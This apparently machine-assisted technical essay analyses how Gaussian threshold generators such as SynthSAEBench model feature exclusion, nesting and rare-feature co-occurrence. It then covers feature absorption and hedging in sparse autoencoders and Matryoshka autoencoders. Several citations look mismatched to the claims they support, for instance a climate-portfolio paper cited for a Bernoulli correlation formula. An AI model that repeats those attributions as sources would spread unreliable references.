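It is also easy to mistake measured firing correlations for the Gaussian correlations in $\mathbf{\Sigma}$. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives $-p/(1-p)$ as the lowest possible firing correlation of two features that both have a firing probability $p$ of at most one half. Exclusive features reach this minimum. For the ten languages it is about −0.11, which happens to equal the Gaussian limit of −1/9. A researcher who copied the measured firing correlations into $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ would therefore get a valid matrix and no error message, but the generated features would have a firing correlation of only about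 −0.035.

### Nesting

A child feature should fire only when its parent does, so $g_{\text{child}} > \tau_{\text{child}}$ must guarantee $g_{\text{parent}} > \tau_{\text{parent}}$. If $\rho$ is below 1, there is again a positive probability that the child's variable is above its threshold while the parent's is below. At $\rho = 1$ the two variables are identical, so the rarer feature always implies the more frequent one.

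A second child also needs a correlation of 1 with the parent, which makes all three normal variables identical. If "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" and are equally frequent, the model therefore makes them fire in exactly the same samples.

A Gaussian threshold model can approximate nesting, but doing so limits how strongly sibling features can exclude each other. If each child has a correlation $c$ with the parent, the correlation between the two children must be at least $2c^2 - 1$, because a correlation matrix can't have a negative determinant. The table shows the effect for a parent that fires in 10% of samples and two children that each fire in 1%.

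| Correlation of child and parent | Child's firings without the parent | Lowest possible correlation of the siblings | Chance that one sibling fires given the other, at that correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | −0.02 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.62 | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 100% |

At a parent-child correlation of 0.9, the nesting is nearly right, but the two siblings fire together about 20 times as often as they would by chance. At 0.7, the siblings can be roughly independent, which is still far from exclusive, and more than a fifth of the child's firings occur without the parent. With four equally correlated children per parent, as in SynthSAEBench's trees, the lowest possible sibling correlation rises to 0.75 when the parent-child correlation is 0.9.

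Measured firing correlations are misleading here too. Two on/off variables reach their highest possible correlation when the rarer one is on only if the other is, and this maximum is below 1 unless they are on equally often. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) gives the formula. For this parent and child, the maximum is 0.30. If a generator used 0.30 as its *Gaussian* correlation, about 69% of the child's firings would occur without the parent.

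### Rare features

At any fixed Gaussian correlation below 1, features lose their tie as they become rarer. When two features with the same threshold $\tau$ both fire, the sum $g_1 + g_2$ exceeds $2\tau$. This sum has variance $2(1+\rho)$, so

$$P(\text{both fire}) \le 1 - \Phi\!\left(\tau\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1+\rho}}\right), \qquad P(\text{one given feature fires}) = 1 - \Phi(\tau).$$

The square root is greater than 1 whenever $\rho$ is below 1. The tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply that, as $\tau$ grows, the probability of exceeding $\tau$ times this factor becomes a vanishing fraction of the probability of exceeding $\tau$. The chance that one feature fires given that the other does therefore goes to zero as both become rarer.

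In a simple topic mixture, by contrast, a topic is present in a share $q$ of samples. When the topic is present, two features fire independently, each with probability $a$, and otherwise neither fires. Each feature therefore fires with probability $qa$ and both fire with probability $qa^2$, so the probability that one fires given that the other does is $a$, however rare the topic is.

| Firing probability of each feature | Chance of one given the other, at Gaussian correlation 0.5 | Lift at Gaussian correlation 0.5 | Same chance in a topic mixture with $a = 0.32$ | Gaussian correlation needed to match the mixture |
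|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.32 | about 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 54 | 0.32 | about 0.84 |

As the features get rarer, the lift rises, but the chance that one fires when the other does falls. The rare features still fire together 54 times as often as they would if they were independent, but when one fires, the other usually doesn't. In the mixture, the two are as closely tied when each fires one time in 1,000 as when each fires one time in ten.

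Statisticians call the limiting value of this chance the tail dependence of the two variables. It is zero for a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, and *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) concludes that the copula is a poor model of how trouble spreads between financial institutions. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* cautions that zero tail dependence doesn't mean full independence in the tail, and the rising lift is consistent with this. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) proves that the usual measure, which treats both variables alike, already gives the maximum for this copula, so looking at pairs in which one variable is more extreme than the other doesn't reveal stronger dependence.

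The best-known use of the Gaussian copula was in credit risk. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) warned that much of what risk managers believed about correlation holds for normal variables and their close relatives but not in general. A year later, David Li proposed a Gaussian copula for the joint default of loans, and the model became popular. A default, much like a rare feature, is a rare event with a threshold, and the model can underestimate the probability of joint defaults. According to *Transport Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2020), critics have named Gaussian dependence as one of the leading causes of the 2008 subprime crisis, though that seems a lot to blame on one formula.

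Financial modellers often switch to a copula based on Student's t distribution, which has positive tail dependence. It would be an awkward choice for features because it has tail dependence even at a correlation of zero, so unrelated rare features would tend to fire together.

This result is weaker than the ones on exclusion and nesting, because a researcher can match each pair by giving rarer features a higher correlation, as the last column of the table shows. The result rules out correlation settings that do not depend on frequency, such as SynthSAEBench's, which uses the same random weights for frequent and rare features. Matching the pairs also has a drawback when more than two features are involved.

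### Groups of three or more

Each feature's firing probability fixes its threshold. Two features with fixed thresholds fire together strictly more often as their Gaussian correlation $\rho$ rises, so each pair's rate of joint firing fixes its $\rho$. A normal distribution with known means and variances has no parameters besides these correlations, so the individual and pairwise firing rates also determine how often larger groups fire together.

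The parity example (Pérez-Reche 2026, in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*) is a counterexample with three features. Features 1 and 2 each fire independently in half of all samples, and feature 3 fires when exactly one of them does. Any two features are independent, but together they determine the third. A Gaussian model fitted to the pairs has three correlations of zero, so it predicts that all three features fire together in 12.5% of samples, when in fact they never do. If feature 3 instead fires when both or neither of the others fire, the pairwise statistics are the same, but all three fire together in 25% of samples.

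The error can be even larger for rare features. Suppose three features each fire with probability $p$, at most one half, and every pair is independent. All three can then fire together at any rate from 0 to $p^2$, but the Gaussian model always gives $p^3$. At a firing probability of 1%, the true rate can be 100 times the model's. Mohammed calls the case of zero joint exclusivity, meaning that the variables are never all positive at once, though smaller groups of them may be.

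Topics are common in text, even if parity may be rare. For example, ten features might each fire in 1% of samples because a topic, present in about 3% of samples, makes each of them fire with probability 0.32. A Gaussian model with equal correlations needs a correlation of about 0.75 to match how often pairs of these features fire together.

| | Topic mixture | Gaussian model with the same pairs |
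|---|---|---|
| Chance of a second feature, given one | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Chance of a third feature, given two | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All ten fire together | once in about 3 million samples | once in about 3,000 samples |

The Gaussian model makes all the features in the group fire together roughly 1,000 times too often. When every pair has the same correlation, the model is equivalent to one shared normal variable plus independent noise for each feature. If the shared variable is extreme enough, every feature is almost certain to fire, whereas in the mixture no feature's chance of firing ever exceeds 0.32. Matching how often pairs of rare features fire together requires a high correlation, which distorts how often larger groups do.

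Exclusion and nesting are relations between pairs of features, so a table of how often each pair fires together records them completely. The entry is zero for exclusive features and the child's own firing probability for nested ones. This information is lost only when the table is converted to a Gaussian correlation matrix. The table doesn't record parity at all, so another pairwise model wouldn't recover it either.

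### The same debate about neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about whether pairwise statistics are enough to describe how larger groups of neurons fire together. In a window of, say, 20 milliseconds, a neuron either fires or stays silent, so a recording of many neurons looks like a table of on/off features. The recording is usually long enough to measure every pair of neurons but far too short to measure every larger group.

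*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, 2006) reports recordings of 40 cells from a salamander's retina during films of natural scenes. Most pairs seemed almost independent, with 90% of the firing correlations between −0.02 and 0.1. But ten cells fired in the same window several times a minute, which would have happened only about once every three weeks if the cells had been independent.

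The researchers then tested whether the pairs could explain the groups. Infinitely many distributions agree with a given set of pair rates, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the firing rates and the pairs. With $z_i$ equal to 1 when cell $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, it can be written as

$$P(\mathbf{z}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} z_i z_j\Big).$$

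Here $h_i$ controls how readily cell $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ controls how strongly cells $i$ and $j$ promote or inhibit each other's firing. This is the Ising model from physics. In groups of ten cells, it captured about 90% of the correlation structure, measured as the drop in entropy relative to independent cells.

This result isn't evidence for the Gaussian threshold model, because the Ising model gives different joint probabilities for larger groups. The Ising model can also approximate exclusion arbitrarily closely in a group of any size, if every $J_{ij}$ is very negative. A child with a very low $h$, and a $J$ with its parent high enough to compensate, fires almost only when the parent does. However, large Ising models need slow iterative sampling, which may get stuck, whereas a Gaussian model produces each sample in one pass.

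In neuroscience, the Gaussian threshold model is called the dichotomized Gaussian. *Generating spike trains with specified correlation coefficients* promoted it as an efficient way to simulate neurons and found that its entropy is close to the maximum over a wide range of settings. In *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010) calculated how far it departs from the Ising model. With five neurons, a firing probability of 0.1 and a firing correlation of 0.1, pairwise correlations account for 98.7% of its correlation structure in the maximum-entropy sense. For very large populations with the same firing probability and correlation, they account for only 57%.

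The higher-order part also grows much faster than the correlation. In the group of five, raising the firing correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 made the higher-order part about ten times larger. This matters for experiments that vary a correlation setting and attribute the effect to correlated pairs, because in a large group the same change also alters how many features fire at once. The effect of a strict limit on active latents depends on that number.

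More detailed models also produce these higher-order effects, which suggests they aren't just a quirk of the threshold. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, fed a common fluctuating input to model neurons that accumulate input until they fire, and found strong correlations beyond pairs. Köster, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Higher-Order Correlations within Cortical Microcolumns*, found that models with higher-order terms did better than the Ising model on recordings from a column of cortex. The review *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018) describes an ongoing debate over how much the difference between the Ising model and the dichotomized Gaussian matters. It recommends the Gaussian version to people who just need to generate data with given correlations.

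The pairwise model did much worse on later recordings of larger groups of neurons. Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, fitted Ising models to groups of up to 100 neurons from the cortex of freely moving rats. Their main score is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than one that treats the neurons as independent. The score was close to 1 for very small groups, fell to about 0.2 at around 40 neurons, and then leveled off.

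They also explain why a pairwise model can look better than it is when tested on small groups of neurons. An independent model's errors come mainly from pairs of neurons firing together, while a pairwise model's come mainly from triples. If far less than one neuron fires per window on average, triples are so rare that the pairwise model appears to fit very well whether or not the true interactions are pairwise. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) concludes more generally that whether a pairwise model fits well depends on the scale of observation as well as on the system.

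The average number of neurons that fire per window corresponds to L0. A theorem that covers values far below 1 therefore gives no assurance at SynthSAEBench's L0 of 34, or at the 200 or so that worked best for probing on Gemma. It doesn't prove failure there either, since Olsen and colleagues note that it makes no prediction outside its range, and features in text may be simpler or more complex than neurons in cortex.

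### Adding rules after the threshold

A generator doesn't have to rely on the threshold alone. SynthSAEBench applies tree rules for parents and siblings after the threshold. How much of the structure that the threshold misses do these rules add?

The trees completely fix the nesting problem for the features in them. A child feature never fires without its parent, whatever the correlation matrix contains, and sibling features don't have to resemble each other.

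Exclusion applies to siblings and their descendants, since a descendant can fire only if all its ancestors do. In the standard configuration, only one branch of a tree can therefore be active at a time, with at most four features on it. Features in different trees, or outside the trees, can't exclude each other. The rule also doesn't guarantee that at least one sibling fires. If the ten languages are placed under a parent that always fires, the formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to compensate for lost firings raises each language's probability from 10% to 19% before the exclusion step. If the draws are independent, about 12% of samples then have no language, and each language fires in 8.8% of samples instead of 10%. Choosing one of the ten at random for each sample would avoid this.

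The parent rule could solve this problem for rare features if a parent stood for a topic and its children could fire together. That would produce the topic mixture described above, in which the chance of one child given another doesn't fall as the topic becomes rarer. The software lets users switch off exclusion for individual parents, but the standard benchmark, SynthSAEBench-16k, applies exclusion to all siblings, so two features on different branches of a tree never fire together. When two features do fire together and neither is an ancestor of the other, their co-occurrence still depends on the Gaussian matrix, and the chance of one given the other falls as they become rarer.

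The trees improve the fit for groups of three or more features only where they happen to encode the right pattern. One could write a rule for parity or any other pattern among three features, but 16,384 features form more than 700 billion triples. Rules are practical only when a few causes, such as a document's language or topic, account for many patterns.

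## What happens when one feature excludes or implies another?

The tree rules in SynthSAEBench make some features strictly exclude or imply others. Whether a generator needs such rules depends on how strict these relations are in natural text and how they affect a sparse autoencoder. Exclusion between rare features has almost no effect on the autoencoder, but when one feature implies another, this changes what the autoencoder's latents represent, even if it has a latent for every feature.

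### One language per document

Language is the clearest case of exclusion in text, because most documents are in only one language. Exclusion is stricter for single tokens than for documents. A French article may quote a German sentence, but each word is still in one language or the other. A few tokens are exceptions. Numbers, names and computer code may not belong to any particular language, and some words belong to two, such as "pain" and "chat", which are also French for "bread" and "cat".

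Two languages can be independent even if few documents contain both. Suppose that 1% of all documents contain some German, and that 1% of documents with French in them do too. Then 99% of French documents contain no German, but the same is true of documents in general, so the lift is 1 and the languages are independent. If 2% of French documents contained German, the lift would be 2 and the languages would occur together more often than expected by chance, which could easily happen in a corpus full of product manuals. By contrast, if 90% of all documents in a mostly English corpus contain English, but only 10% of those with French in them do, the lift is 0.11. That is strong exclusion, even though one French document in ten also contains English.

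Measuring how strongly languages exclude each other requires the share of documents that mix each pair of languages, not only the overall share of mixed documents. The papers on hedging and Matryoshka autoencoders use the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection, as training data, but they don't report these shares for it.

Suppose a generator draws each token independently, and 1% of its tokens are French. Even if no token is ever in two languages, the chance that a 1,000-token document contains no French is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000, so almost every document mixes languages. The share of web documents that mix languages is uncertain, but it is lower than 99.996%, so the exact figure hardly matters for judging this generator.

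### Exclusion in a correlation table

If two features never fire together, the firing correlation depends only on how frequent they are:

$$\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{p_1\,p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}$$

The lift is 0 in every row of the following table, whose firing probabilities are invented.

| Two exclusive features | Firing correlation | Joint firings per million tokens if they were independent |
|---|---|---|
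| "in English" (90%) and "in French" (1%) | −0.30 | 9,000 |
| "in French" (1%) and "in German" (1%) | −0.010 | 100 |
| Two features at 0.1% each | −0.001 | 1 |

The last row is the typical case for specific concepts. Its correlation rounds to zero at two decimals, so total exclusion looks like no relation. It is also about the same size as the firing correlation of 0.0007 that two equally rare features get from a typical positive entry in SynthSAEBench's random matrix. Yet those two features fire together 1.7 times as often as chance, while the pair in the last row never fires together.

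Exclusion between rare features is also hard to detect in data. If two independent features each fire on 0.1% of samples, they will fire together once on average in a million independent samples, with a 37% chance of never firing together. With ten million samples, that chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. Detecting exclusion in text takes more tokens than this, because neighboring tokens are about the same things and so carry less information than independent samples.

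### Harry Potter and French poetry

The earlier limit on how much of "Harry Potter" a latent for "French poetry" can contain becomes an exact value if the two features exclude each other. Let feature 1 have a latent and feature 2 have none. The mixed-in part was $\varepsilon = P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ and the decoder's constant offset $b = P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$. With exclusion, $P(2 \mid 1)$ is zero, so

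$$b = \frac{p_2}{1-p_1}, \qquad \varepsilon = -\frac{p_2}{1-p_1} \approx -p_2.$$

To first order, the size of the negative part equals the firing probability of the missing feature, which is again 0.001 if "Harry Potter" fires on one token in 1,000. The missing feature is usually the rarer of the two, since an autoencoder with too few latents does best to keep the frequent features. Even this small value assumes that the two features never fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a negative part because the two features have nothing to do with each other, but that might equally describe independent features, for which the negative part is zero.

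The formula also shows that the negative part exactly cancels the offset. The decoder adds 0.001 of "Harry Potter" to every reconstruction, which is the best guess without other information, and the French poetry latent subtracts it where "Harry Potter" can't occur. This reduces the squared error by $p_1 p_2^2/(1-p_1)$. With both features at 0.001, the reduction is about a billionth, or one part in a million of the error on the missing feature. In the model with two features and one latent, the gain was nearly 2% and training found it, but it seems doubtful that training would find a gain this small among the noise.

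Many small negative parts could still add up. Suppose $N$ missing features each fire with probability $p$, have directions at right angles to each other, and all exclude the feature that the latent tracks. Together, their negative parts have length $p\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{pm}$, where $m = Np$ is the average number of missing features that fire per token. With $p = 0.001$ and ten missing features per token, this length is 0.1, which is noticeable next to the latent's own direction of length 1. This is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because many missing features will be roughly independent of the latent's feature, and each latent that fires on a token cancels only part of the offset.

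A missing feature matters more when it is common. If "in English" fires on 90% of tokens and has no latent, the offset contains about 0.9 of it, and a latent for "in French" has to contain about −0.9 of it. An autoencoder might well leave English out, because a latent for it would take up one of the few active places on nine tokens out of ten, while the offset takes up none. *Feature Hedging* describes the offset similarly, as a feature that is always on. The effect on "in French" is a prediction from the formula and not a finding, but it suggests looking for the effects of exclusion in language features rather than in "Harry Potter".

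*Sparse but Wrong* is mainly about autoencoders whose L0 is too low, and the case for exclusive features is even weaker there. Its proof for two features and a single active latent requires that the features sometimes fire together. Exclusive features never do, so they never both need the one active latent. In the experiment with negative mixing, the features each fired in 40% of samples, with a correlation of −0.4. If features that common were exclusive, their firing correlation would be −0.67. The experiment therefore tested common features that fire together less often than chance, rather than rare features that never fire together.

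Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that negative parts help explain why steering often works poorly. Researchers steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations to change its behavior, and the negative of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept. For rare features that exclude each other, the negative parts are probably too small to have much effect on steering. Positive mixing, or negative mixing with common features, seems a more likely cause of the poor results.

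### Nesting in a correlation table

For nesting, a firing correlation is at least clearly different from zero, but it gives little idea of how strict the relation is. Suppose that "starts with S" fires on 10% of tokens and "is the word *short*" on 0.1%. The second always implies the first, so they fire together on 0.1% of tokens and

$$\phi = \frac{0.001 - 0.0001}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.999}} \approx 0.095.$$

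A feature that never fires without another can still have a low firing correlation with it, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hierarchy "an even more extreme form of correlation" in their discussion of SynthSAEBench. The correlation can be 0.095, the same as for two features that each fire on 1% of tokens and accompany each other only about 10% of the time. A researcher who keeps only correlations above 0.1 to save space would then discard a relation that has no exceptions.

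Allowing exceptions barely changes the firing correlation. If the child fired without its parent in 5% of its firings, the correlation would be 0.090. The share of the child's firings in which the parent also fires is the better measure of the implication, and it would fall from 100% to 95%.

### How absorption works

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified the failure that nesting causes in autoencoders with enough latents. They put four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. Feature 0 fired in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

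The researchers then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, though it still fired in 5% of samples overall. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on the directions of both features. This is absorption, with feature 0 as the parent and feature 1 as the child. Features 2 and 3 weren't affected.

Absorption costs no accuracy, because the child never fires without its parent. When the child fires, its latent can supply both directions, and the reconstruction is as good as if two latents had fired. The paper's proof uses a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The child's latent has the direction $\mathbf{d}_{\text{child}} + \delta\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}}$, and the latents take these values:

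| | Parent fires alone | Parent and child fire |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Child's latent | 0 | 1 |

The two latents rebuild the activation perfectly at every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which on average is

$$P(\text{parent alone}) + (2 - \delta)\,P(\text{child}).$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, at a rate equal to the child's firing probability. In the experiment it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

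The proof slightly overstates the incentive for absorption because it lets the child's direction grow to a length of $\sqrt{2}$, whereas many autoencoders keep every direction at length 1. With that constraint, the child's latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1, and the sum falls only to about 0.27. The incentive is smaller but remains, and absorption doesn't increase the reconstruction error at any point.

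Rarity also weakens the incentive for absorption less than the incentive for hedging between exclusive features. If the child feature becomes ten times rarer, the gain from absorption becomes ten times smaller. If two exclusive features both become ten times rarer, the gain from hedging becomes about a thousand times smaller, because it contains the product $p_1 p_2^2$.

### Absorption without perfect nesting

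Real features probably don't all fire at a fixed strength, and few concepts imply others without exception. Chanin and colleagues tested both complications. When they varied the parent's strength a little, its latent fired weakly alongside the child, with a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and did not fire when the parent was weaker than usual. When they let the child fire without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features fired, and the child's latent supplied the rest. Absorption then introduces an error when the child fires alone, because its latent still adds some of the parent's direction.

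They also found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. This model had 12 features. The parent fired in 40% of samples, the child accompanied it 60% of the time, and the other ten features each fired in 15% of samples. The autoencoder was limited to an average of two active latents per sample, slightly below the true L0 of 2.14 that those probabilities imply. Later results in *Sparse but Wrong* imply that this low limit alone would cause some mixing. But the parent's latent did not fire when the child was present, and the child's latent included the parent's direction, which is a pattern typical of absorption.

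Absorption doesn't require perfect nesting, so a Gaussian correlation matrix could cause partial absorption without any tree rules. The correlation would have to be very high, such as the 0.9 in the earlier table of parents and children, where the nesting was nearly exact. At 0.05, the typical size in SynthSAEBench's random matrix, the child fires without the parent nearly nine times in ten, so there is nothing to absorb.

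### "Short" and "starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to find absorption in language models. Every alphabetic token has exactly one first letter, so "starts with S" excludes the 25 other letters, and the word "short" always implies "starts with S". They gave Gemma-2-2b a few examples, asked it for the first letter of a word, and examined its activations at that word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to find where the model represents each letter.

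They examined Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for this model. One autoencoder on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. The second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

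The researchers then switched off one latent at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. For "short", the latent for the word had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the small S component, and the child's latent had taken over the parent's function.

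They used this test to define an absorption rate. It is the share of tokens, among those whose first letter the probe classifies correctly, on which the letter's own latents do not activate and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has the dominant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases in which the letter's latent activates only weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only up to layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter's information to later tokens.

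Spelling is a convenient test because the nesting is exact and easy to check, but it may not be representative. Thousands of tokens share a first letter, an autoencoder can easily recognize each one, and a token's first letter never depends on context. "Dog" implies "animal" less reliably, because the word also appears in "hot dog". The experiments with imperfect nesting suggest that absorption would be partial for such concepts, and the standard rate would then miss most of it.

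*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a less mechanical concept, from a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names like "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Anyone who used the general latent in the larger autoencoder to count references to girls would miss mentions of "Lily", a main character.

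### When the child has no latent

Absorption requires a latent for the child feature. Without one, the parent's latent mixes in part of the child's direction, which is called hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent on a parent that fired in 25% of samples and a child that accompanied it 20% of the time. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent.

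That quarter is close to what theory gives. If the autoencoder uses one direction for both encoding and decoding, and no offsets, the direction with the smallest squared error is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose child component is 0.24 times its parent component. For a child that accompanies its parent in three samples out of four, with the parent firing in 40% of samples, the same calculation gives 0.85. The latent is then almost an equal mixture.

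When one feature implies another, a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixing, although it did for ordinary positive correlation. The child feature fires only when the parent does, so mixing it into the parent's latent never makes that latent fire more often.

Nesting also causes more hedging than exclusion at realistic frequencies. The simple formula gives $\varepsilon = P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent})$, which is 0.01 for a child with frequency 0.001 under a parent with frequency 0.1. This is ten times the size of the negative part that the same missing feature would leave in a latent whose feature excludes it. If a parent always occurs with exactly one of 100 equally frequent children, and none of the children has a latent, the parts they add to the parent's latent sum to a vector of length 0.1.

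Hedging and absorption therefore distort a parent's latent in opposite ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have its own latent? | No | Yes |
| Source of the incentive | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Parent's latent when the child fires | Too strong | Too weak or silent |
| Autoencoders with the worst problem | Narrow | Wide |

A researcher can't escape both by choosing a width. Fewer latents mean more hedging and more latents mean more absorption.

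### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues designed an autoencoder to keep general latents intact as the number of specific ones grows. They named it after the Russian nesting dolls. It has an ordinary encoder and decoder, but the training loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each of which uses only the first $m$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \,\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}_m \rVert^2$$

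All the weights $\beta_m$ are 1 in the original version. For Gemma-2-2b, the researchers used 65,536 latents and five values of $m$, starting at 2,048. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the others. If the "starts with S" latent is among them and the "short" latent isn't, then when "starts with S" fails to fire on the word "short", the small reconstruction loses the letter and its error rises, so absorption is now penalized.

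On synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, an ordinary autoencoder absorbed parent features into child features, while the Matryoshka version recovered nearly the true directions. On Gemma, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka version had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. It also used one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK autoencoder used three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

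This is strong evidence that absorption comes from the training objective and not from a peculiarity of the model's features. But because of how the loss works, the protection applies only when parent and child are on different sides of a boundary between groups. The word "the" is more frequent than most general concepts, so its latent could easily end up among the first 2,048 together with "starts with T", and then nothing would discourage absorption between the two. Bussmann and colleagues also tried boundaries that change at random from batch to batch, which should make this less common, but fixed boundaries scored slightly better on Gemma.

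The larger problem is hedging, which narrow autoencoders like the first group do. When the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct a token like "short" without a latent for that word, the error is smaller if the "starts with S" latent includes a little of its most frequent children. The later groups can correct the final reconstruction, but the parent's direction remains distorted.

Absorption and hedging have opposite signs in the parent's encoder, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving the smaller reconstructions less weight. In a model with one parent and three children, each accompanying the parent 15% of the time, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction gave almost perfect latents. A weight of zero led to absorption, and a very large weight led to hedging. On Gemma, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 from each group to the next smaller one improved several measures.

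The balance depends on the children having similar frequencies. When the three children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise was a weight of 0.17, but the parent's latent still hedged the most frequent child and lost a little to absorption by the rarest. Children in text surely differ at least this much. For example, "the" and "thimble" both start with T, but "the" is far more common.

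The nested loss also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Do natural concepts form trees?

In a tree, every feature has one parent. Some parts of language nearly fit this structure, such as biological species or places within countries, but most words belong to several categories. "Canada" is a country, a part of North America and a word that starts with C, and none of these categories contains another. *A is for Absorption* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a first. The second autoencoder broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

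The incentive for absorption should be stronger when a child has several parents. Suppose a child has three parents, and all four features are equally strong and at right angles to each other. Without absorption, four latents fire with a value of 1 each. With full absorption, one latent of length 1 fires with a value of 2. The L1 penalty falls by half, compared with 29% for a single parent. A synthetic tree with one parent per child therefore probably understates the incentive.

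Matryoshka autoencoders need only an order in which general latents come before specific ones, not a tree, so "Canada" can come after all its parents. The trees in SynthSAEBench are more restrictive and unusually regular. The generator assigns features to them in order of frequency, one level at a time, so siblings have almost equal firing probabilities except near the very top. Hedging and absorption are easiest to balance when sibling probabilities are this close.

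The same ordering creates a conflict with exclusion. If only one of four siblings can fire at a time, and only when the parent does, their firing probabilities can't add up to more than the parent's. But under a power law with exponent 0.5, a feature has to rank about 16 times lower than its parent to be a quarter as frequent, and few children in these trees rank that low. For most parents, the four target probabilities therefore add up to more than the parent's, so the children must fire less often than specified, whatever correction is applied.

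Some categories, such as red objects and triangles, overlap without either implying the other. Bussmann and colleagues note that a sparsity objective encourages a latent for "red triangle" even when the model represents color and shape separately, because one latent can then represent both properties. "Red triangle" implies both "red" and "triangle", so an autoencoder can create nesting that isn't in the model. They also cite a finding that when researchers doubled the size of an autoencoder, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts.

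Latents therefore don't reliably show which features nest. Absorption can even make nested features look mutually exclusive. Once the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", the two latents never fire together. In the earlier example, the features have a firing correlation of 0.095, but their latents have one of about −0.010, as two exclusive features would. A researcher who fitted a correlation matrix to these latents would generate synthetic features that fire together less often than chance where the real ones nest.

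## What do long-tailed frequencies do to correlation?

Most words in a language are rare, and most features probably are too. Zipf's law holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed the law exactly, the most common word would make up 8% of a text, and the 10,000th would appear about eight times in a million words. The 240 or so most common words would make up half of the text.

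Under a power law, frequency is proportional to $\text{rank}^{-s}$, and Zipf's law is the case $s = 1$. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $-s$.

### How often latents fire

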